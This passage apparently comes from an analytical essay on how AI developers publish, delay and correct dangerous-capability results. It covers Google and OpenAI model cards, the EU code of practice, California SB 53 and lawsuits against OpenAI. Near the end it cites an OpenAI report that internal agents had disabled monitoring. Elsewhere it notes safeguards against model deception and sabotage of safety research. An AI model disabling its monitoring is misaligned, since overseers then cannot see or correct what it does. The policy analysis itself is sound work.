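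Critics mainly complained that Google had broken a promise. At the White House in July 2023, it had agreed to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the existing frontier, including dangerous-capability tests where it could responsibly disclose them. Transformer argued that transparency is the only way to enforce good practice when companies regulate themselves, and that without a card, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had run any safety tests. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety later.

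The April card didn't end the dispute. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) quotes a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome." Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thought it gave too little information, too late, for anyone to verify Google's commitments.

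Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a release. The promises critics quoted set no deadline, and by using the word "experimental", Google implied that the release that mattered was still to come. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that in August, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

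The lawmakers were right about the definition. An attacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and a company that decides when a model stops being experimental sets its own deadline. Companies have similar discretion over the word "frontier". OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it didn't consider the model a frontier model.

In another case, Google did delay a wider release for testing. It announced in *Gemini 2.5* in May that it was taking "extra time" for more frontier safety evaluations of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August. Unlike holding back only the report, holding back a model protects the public while the tests finish.

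### Timing and corrections since then

Google's timing has improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers dangerous capabilities separately from the model card, came out in November 2025, the same month as the card. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* followed in February 2026. It discloses that the model reached the cyber alert threshold, according to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents.

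OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking on release day in March 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it published its "cannot rule out" judgement 25 days before the definite classification. It also explained why it had corrected Astra's HealthBench scores. Outside evidence can still arrive after a release. SecureBio's public summary on Astra came out 15 days after the model.

Both companies could keep better records of what they change. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has one column for the "published or updated date". The entry for Gemini 4 Argon is "Updated 13 October 2026", which doesn't show when the card first appeared or what Google changed. Google keeps a better record for its safety framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four dated versions, from 17 May 2024 to 17 April 2026.

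The web version of the deep research card, which OpenAI also dates 25 February 2025, differs from the PDF without any visible explanation. It has a table of capability thresholds in place of the PDF's list of risks and safeguards. One threshold is for AI self-improvement, which is not among the four risk categories in the card's text. OpenAI probably made this change by mistake when moving the document to a new website, but a reader with only the web version could not find the missing list.

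### When an early figure makes readers worse off

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Model B is dangerous. Taking precautions prevents the harm completely but means a loss of 1 unit. Without them, a dangerous model causes a loss of 10 units. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so a reader without a figure takes precautions and loses 1.

The developer then publishes an estimate. Its method raises a false alarm on 20% of safe models and detects a share s of dangerous ones. If the reader obeys the estimate and takes precautions only after an alarm, the expected cost has three parts:

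- false alarms: 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16
- detected dangers: 0.2 × s × 1 = 0.2s
- missed dangers: 0.2 × (1 − s) × 10 = 2 − 2s

The total is 2.16 − 1.8s, which is below 1 only if s is above about 0.64. If the estimate is weaker than that, an obedient reader would have been better off with a blank result.

A reader who knows s can do better by not always following the report. Precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, and the reader can calculate the chance that remains after an all-clear.

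| Share of dangerous models detected (s) | Expected cost of obeying the estimate | Chance of danger after an all-clear | Expected cost for a reader who knows s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 13.5% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.5% | 0.45 |

At s = 0.5, the informed reader keeps the precautions even after an all-clear, so their loss is 1 and publishing the estimate does not increase it. The obedient reader's loss is 1.26. If the developer had claimed that its method detects 95% of dangerous models, the reader would have expected a loss of 0.45. The harm comes from overstating the estimate's reliability, which a developer can avoid while still publishing the number.

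The result also depends on what the reader would do without a figure. Someone who puts the chance of danger at only 5% takes no precautions, at an expected loss of 0.5. Even the weak estimate with s = 0.5 helps this reader slightly. An alarm raises the chance of danger to about 12%, enough to justify precautions, and following the estimate reduces the expected loss to 0.465.

A weak estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A warning can prompt complacent readers to act, while reassurance can persuade careful readers to drop precautions that are still worthwhile. Developers should therefore be quicker to publish provisional bad news than provisional good news. For example, they could have published Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber alert and deep research's Medium rating in cybersecurity before the full reports, since both were bad news. A developer that publishes bad news early should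 also state which tests are still running, or readers will assume that no warning means no danger.

### What a provisional figure needs

A provisional figure needs a label that describes the result rather than the product. Gemini's users could tell from the labels "experimental" and "preview" that the model might change, but not that dangerous-capability results were still to come.

Google labelled its results much more clearly for the version it released on 6 May, which Kilpatrick (2025) says in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* came "a couple of weeks early". Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests because cybersecurity was the only area in which the March version had reached an alert threshold. The new version solved 22 of 48 challenges and the old one solved 21. For the other three areas, Google marked the new version's results "N/A" and explained that it was relying on the March version's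 results.

The developer should also describe its method and how well it has worked before, as Model B's developer does by basing its range on past errors. A conventional interval can be much less informative. OpenAI warned in the deep research card that its intervals might be too narrow because they account for chance in the model's attempts but not in the choice of problems. Suppose a model always solves five of ten problems and never solves the other five. OpenAI's method would give an interval from 50% to 50%, though the model could easily score 30% or 70% on ten new problems.

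A developer that knows whether a figure is likely to be too high or too low should tell readers. OpenAI called its dangerous-capability results a lower bound, as it later did for GPT-5.4. It also warned that the model's 13% hallucination rate was an overestimate, because some of the test's own answers were out of date. For example, the model might correctly name more of a famous person's children than the answer key listed. Readers can adjust for both errors only because OpenAI stated their direction.

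Giving a date for the update lets readers see when it is late, which they can't do if the report is only "coming soon." OpenAI's promise was better than that because it was tied to the Plus launch, which the company had its own reasons to want. A calendar date is better still, since a company can postpone a launch. The EU's code of practice formalizes this idea by letting a developer file an interim report before the full one.

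The change record should show the old figure next to the new one. Google's April and May model cards report different safety results for the same March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Safety violations, images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6% | +4.3% |

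These tests cover everyday safety, not dangerous capabilities. Google explained that it had switched to improved evaluations and warned readers not to compare the results with those in earlier cards. It added a footnote about a change in row order but didn't print the old figures, so only someone who had saved the April card could see that most of the reported improvement on images was gone.

The May card also contains the recalculated AI research score that Stein-Perlman pointed out, a RE-Bench average of 0.73, but not the old score. Elsewhere in the card, Google puts the model's average at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance". The two statements may use different baselines, since 0.73 is relative to a human-written reference solution, or Google may have corrected the number and forgotten to update the sentence. METR handled its own March 2026 correction better by stating how much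 its figures had changed.

For Model B, a complete record might look like this.

| When | Virology entry |
|---|---|
| Release day | "About 54 (46 to 62). Provisional: we estimated this from two other biology tests. If it is wrong, it is probably too low. Measured score due in week 6." |
| Week 6 | "53 (46 to 60), measured on the released version. Replaces the estimate of about 54." |
| Week 9 | "58 (51 to 65). Replaces 53. We had marked ten correct answers as wrong. The score is now above our cutoff of 55, and we have begun further tests." |

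The last entry is embarrassing for the developer but the most useful one to readers. Without the old score beside it, readers could not see that the model had crossed the cutoff.

### Do readers notice the correction?

One objection to publishing early is that people remember the first figure and miss the replacement. The 2025 cases provide some support for this. The page for *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by Bowen and colleagues, is dated 17 July 2025 but still describes the deep research card as something OpenAI has promised, although OpenAI had published it 142 days earlier. The page probably reuses older text.

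OpenAI's own announcement has the same problem. OpenAI has added five dated notes about new features and wider access to the top of the page, the latest from February 2026. None mentions the card, and the paragraph from 3 February still contains the promise to publish it. In August 2025, Nolan described Google's April card and June report but not the dangerous-capability results that came out between them.

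In all of these examples, however, people remembered that a result was missing. If a developer leaves a cell blank for six weeks, people may still think a year later that it never ran the test.

In the decision example, suppose Model B's estimate has s = 0.8. Readers who follow it lose 0.72 instead of 1 in the six weeks before the measured score arrives, which is 0.28 less. The measured score is perfect, and readers who follow it lose 0.2 every six weeks. The model then stays in use for another 48 weeks, or eight more six-week periods. A reader who never sees the measured score loses an extra 0.52 in each period, or 4.16 in total. Early publication therefore does more harm than good on average if more than about 7% of readers miss the replacement.

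That demanding standard assumes that these inattentive readers would have noticed a first report published six weeks after launch. Many probably would have missed it and gone on paying 1 in every period, so the estimate would have saved them money throughout. The developer can help the other readers by putting the correction at the top of the original document instead of in a new one.

The other objection is that the promised update may never come. In these two cases it did. OpenAI published its card when it opened deep research to Plus subscribers, and Google published the technical report it had promised, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). But journalists were watching both companies closely. According to Dataconomy, Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it announced that February, and as of mid-April 2025 it had published no report on the smaller Gemini 2.5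 Flash.

Developers can also drop general promises. In the April card, Google promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". In the May card, it left out this promise and said only that it may update its cards "from time-to-time". Google used the same phrase in February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A developer can make its promise more credible by committing to a consequence for missing the deadline. In Model B's first entry, the developer could add: "If we have not published a measured score by the end of week 6, we will treat the model as past the virology threshold until we do." Readers would then have some protection even if the update never came, and the developer would have a reason to finish the test.

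## What the law says about missing, estimated and redacted results

The EU and California now require the largest AI companies to disclose some information about dangerous capabilities, but a developer that promises a virology score by week 6 does so voluntarily. The EU's rules mostly cover what a developer tells a regulator in private, while California's cover what it tells the public, so a missing result can be lawful under one set of rules and unlawful under the other.

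### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale dangers, which it calls systemic risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show that they do in another way. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

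The safety chapter is available in an unofficial copy, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Each signatory sends the EU's AI Office a detailed document on every covered model. The code calls this document a "Model Report", but "filing" is clearer here because the document need not be public.

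Signatories have to make some estimates, but they don't have to estimate missing test scores. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A risk tier is the code's version of a capability threshold. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also use forecasts produced jointly with other developers. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and a single word such as "moderate" can be enough.

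Model B's developer could therefore satisfy both measures without printing a virology figure. It couldn't replace all testing with estimates, because Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations for each systemic risk, and the code lists biological weapons as one. But the code doesn't name the tests a developer must run.

The developer also has to add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). The margin must allow for weak elicitation, capability gains after the assessment, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Model B's developer can use the eight-point error on its estimate of 54 to account for historical accuracy. With that margin the score could be 62, so the developer can't treat the model as below its cutoff of 55. Even a measured score of 53% would exceed the cutoff if the developer added one standard error of 3.5 points.

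The code calls for an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify how large it should be. A developer could choose a small one, though it would have to argue in its filing that this was enough.

### What the AI Office sees

Under Measure 7.3, the filing must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The developer must also describe how it elicited the model's capabilities and scored the answers, and how the scores compare with human baselines and across versions and settings. Model B's developer would have to report both the 49% score with refusals and the 68% score from the version trained not to refuse. It would also have to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

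Silently omitting a result is therefore much harder to justify in the filing than in a public report. A developer could argue that a result isn't relevant, but this would be difficult for a virology score. The developer also can't redact the filing unless national security law requires the redaction.

The code also covers some causes of unusable results. It says testers should have enough time and staff to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, and gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. SecureBio had less than that for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 15 days, and only five with the launch candidates. This doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are an example and SecureBio was not the only tester.

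### Fifteen business days

The filing is due by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.7, a developer can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover

- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
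- how it decided to go ahead, including any influence from outside evaluators or governments
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique.

This list does not include the test results that Measure 7.3 requires, so for three weeks the AI Office might have the developer's argument for releasing Model B but no virology score.

The developer can't use those three weeks to finish assessing the model, because Measure 1.2 requires the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. Model B's virology score is expected six weeks (30 business days) after release, twice the permitted delay. The developer could still launch on time if its other biology tests and a wide safety margin were enough to complete the assessment. If it needs the virology result to judge the risk acceptable, it has to delay the release until it has that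 result.

When the measured score is available, the developer must update its filing if the score materially undermines the case for release (Measure 7.6). The correction from 53% to 58% would probably require an update if the developer had relied on the model being below its cutoff. The update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Office must receive it within five business days of the developer's approval.

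If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that could undermine its case, it must finish the new assessment and update the filing before releasing the changed version. One of the code's examples is allowing the model more computing time at inference, which is relevant to cases like GPT-5.4 Pro. A developer must also update the filing for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

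### A shorter version for the public

Readers outside the AI Office get much less information. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its filing only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include a high-level description of the assessment results and safeguards. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure doesn't require it to mark what it removed. A signatory could give the AI Office every virology result and tell the public only that biological risk is "moderate".

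This makes sense for jailbreaks and hazardous questions. For an ordinary score, it leaves the reader no better off, except that a regulator has probably seen the number.

A developer can skip even the summary if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It can also skip independent outside evaluation and, if the comparison holds for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for each risk:

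- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This is a stricter version of the proxy reasoning xAI used when it applied its Grok 4 assessments to Grok 4 Fast. The developer must run some tests on the new model and allow a wide margin for uncertainty. Model B would probably fail the second condition, since it beat Model A by an average of seven points on two biology tests.

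The weak point is the choice of reference model. Normally a reference model must have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the filing. But a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can qualify without either if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. So a poorly tested model from early 2025 could become the standard for a later one. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

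### How the EU is enforcing its rules

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

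The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. Those questions did not concern missing test results.

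Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about evaluation results, since the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. This criticism is fair, because the duty to report "all results" does little good if the AI Office can't tell whether a developer has done so.

At a July meeting with the code's signatories, the AI Office presented ways to supplement earlier tests with data on how people use a released model, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data could show that an estimate was too low, but only after release.

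### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main safety duties apply to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The text is available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

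A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few specified dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

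Before or at the time of releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, the developer must publish a transparency report. A system card can serve as the report. It has to give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
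- other steps it took to follow the framework.

The word "summaries" is ambiguous. A developer might claim that "below our cutoff on all biology tests" summarises Model B's results, even though it omits the 53% figure. The statute doesn't require confidence intervals, details of refusals or most of the other items on the STREAM checklist. It encourages developers to follow best practice but doesn't oblige them to.

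SB 53 is stricter than the EU code about timing, because it has no grace period for a late report. It also makes it harder to delay a report by calling a model "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The law excepts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which would cover an outside tester but would be hard to apply to a public launch. The term "substantially modified" is less firm, because each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to need a new report.

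The statute forbids any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim isn't protected.

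Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require an attestation from an independent body, so readers still have to trust the developer's description of what it removed.

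New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law is SB 315. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Four entries for Model B

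Suppose Model B's developer is large enough to be covered by SB 53 and has signed the EU code. The model's virology entry could be a blank, a declared omission, a labelled estimate or an unlabelled estimate. The table gives the most natural reading of each text, but a court might read either text differently.

| Virology entry | In the EU filing | In the public report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | A breach if the developer has a relevant result | A breach if the test was part of an assessment under the framework and the report doesn't summarise its result |
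| "No result: testing was still under way at release" | Acceptable only if the risk assessment was complete without it | Lawful if true, unless the framework required the test before release |
| "About 54 (46 to 62). Estimated from two other biology tests, not measured" | Acceptable as supporting evidence, with a safety margin | Lawful if made in good faith and reasonable |
| "54" | A breach, because the filing must describe how the developer got its results | Probably a misleading statement |

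The ban on misleading statements may not cover a blank by itself, because a blank isn't a statement. But leaving out a result can make the surrounding text misleading. For example, if a developer deletes a virology score of 68% and its report says "We completed our biology tests and found nothing of concern", that sentence is misleading. If the developer never ran the test and its framework didn't call for it, the blank is probably lawful.

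A developer can safely report "No result" only if it has no result. If it has a score, it cannot claim good faith because it knows the statement is false. It could instead write "We have withheld this score on public-safety grounds", but only if it has a real public-safety reason. SB 53 also protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, which makes a false "No result" riskier for the company.

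A labelled estimate can qualify for the exception even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the measured score is 75%. The developer would still have a good claim to the exception, because it told readers that 54% was an estimate, explained the method and based the range on past errors. Its claim would be much weaker if it had trained Model B heavily on virology papers and hadn't said so, because it would have known of a specific reason to expect a higher score, and a range ending at 62% would no longer be reasonable.

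The unlabelled "54" is misleading even if the true score is 54%, because readers who see it in a column headed "% correct" will assume the developer ran the test. Whether the test was run is material here because 54 is just below the cutoff of 55, and readers would take it as evidence that no further tests were needed. An unlabelled estimate of 15 might be less serious, since even a large error would leave the model well below the cutoff.

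### Allegations against OpenAI

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 was about a promised safeguard rather than a missing result. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release.

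OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, a High cybersecurity rating alone doesn't trigger the extra safeguards.

The reply may be correct, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the report explained the framework or changed its meaning when the original wording supports both readings. If the report only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI did nothing wrong. If it changed the meaning, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project couldn't sue under SB 53 to settle the dispute, because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

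California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. In his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes similar claims and doesn't mention SB 53.

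Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive and blames its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" for uncertainty about the remaining risk. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. A court has yet to decide Bonta's allegations.

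### Does the ban encourage silence?

A cautious lawyer might advise Model B's developer to leave the cell blank and make no claim, because an estimate of 54 could turn out to be wrong and lead to an accusation of misleading the public. On this view, a law against misleading statements gives readers fewer figures without making the remaining ones much better.

SB 53 limits this effect in two ways. It requires the developer to summarise the results of assessments under its framework, and its good-faith exception protects estimates that readers can use, which have a label, a method and a range. The ban mainly discourages unlabelled estimates, which do more harm than omitted results.

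The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. The EU's 3% would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

The lawyer's worry is more convincing when it concerns other laws. The good-faith exception applies only to SB 53's own ban, and the statute leaves other legal remedies intact. The exception would not necessarily protect a developer from a claim of unfair business practices, where much more money may be at stake. In the Hugging Face case, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. It also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that internal agents had disabled monitoring. A company whose published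 findings are used against it in a lawsuit may well publish fewer of them. But the state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so withholding the findings would have carried legal risk too.

A second problem is that SB 53 makes specific frameworks riskier for developers than vague ones. The law makes the promises in a framework enforceable, and its good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to follow the framework. A developer that promises to run a 200-question virology test before every release can be fined if it doesn't, but if it promises only "appropriate biological testing", a violation is much harder to prove.

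The same incentive could affect precautionary classifications. The Midas Project used OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex to argue that further safeguards were mandatory. If every precautionary rating brings legal duties, companies may become less willing to say they "cannot rule out" a danger.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

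A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Model B's developer removes a promised virology test and the change is material, readers can find the removal by comparing the two versions, even if the next model report doesn't mention virology.
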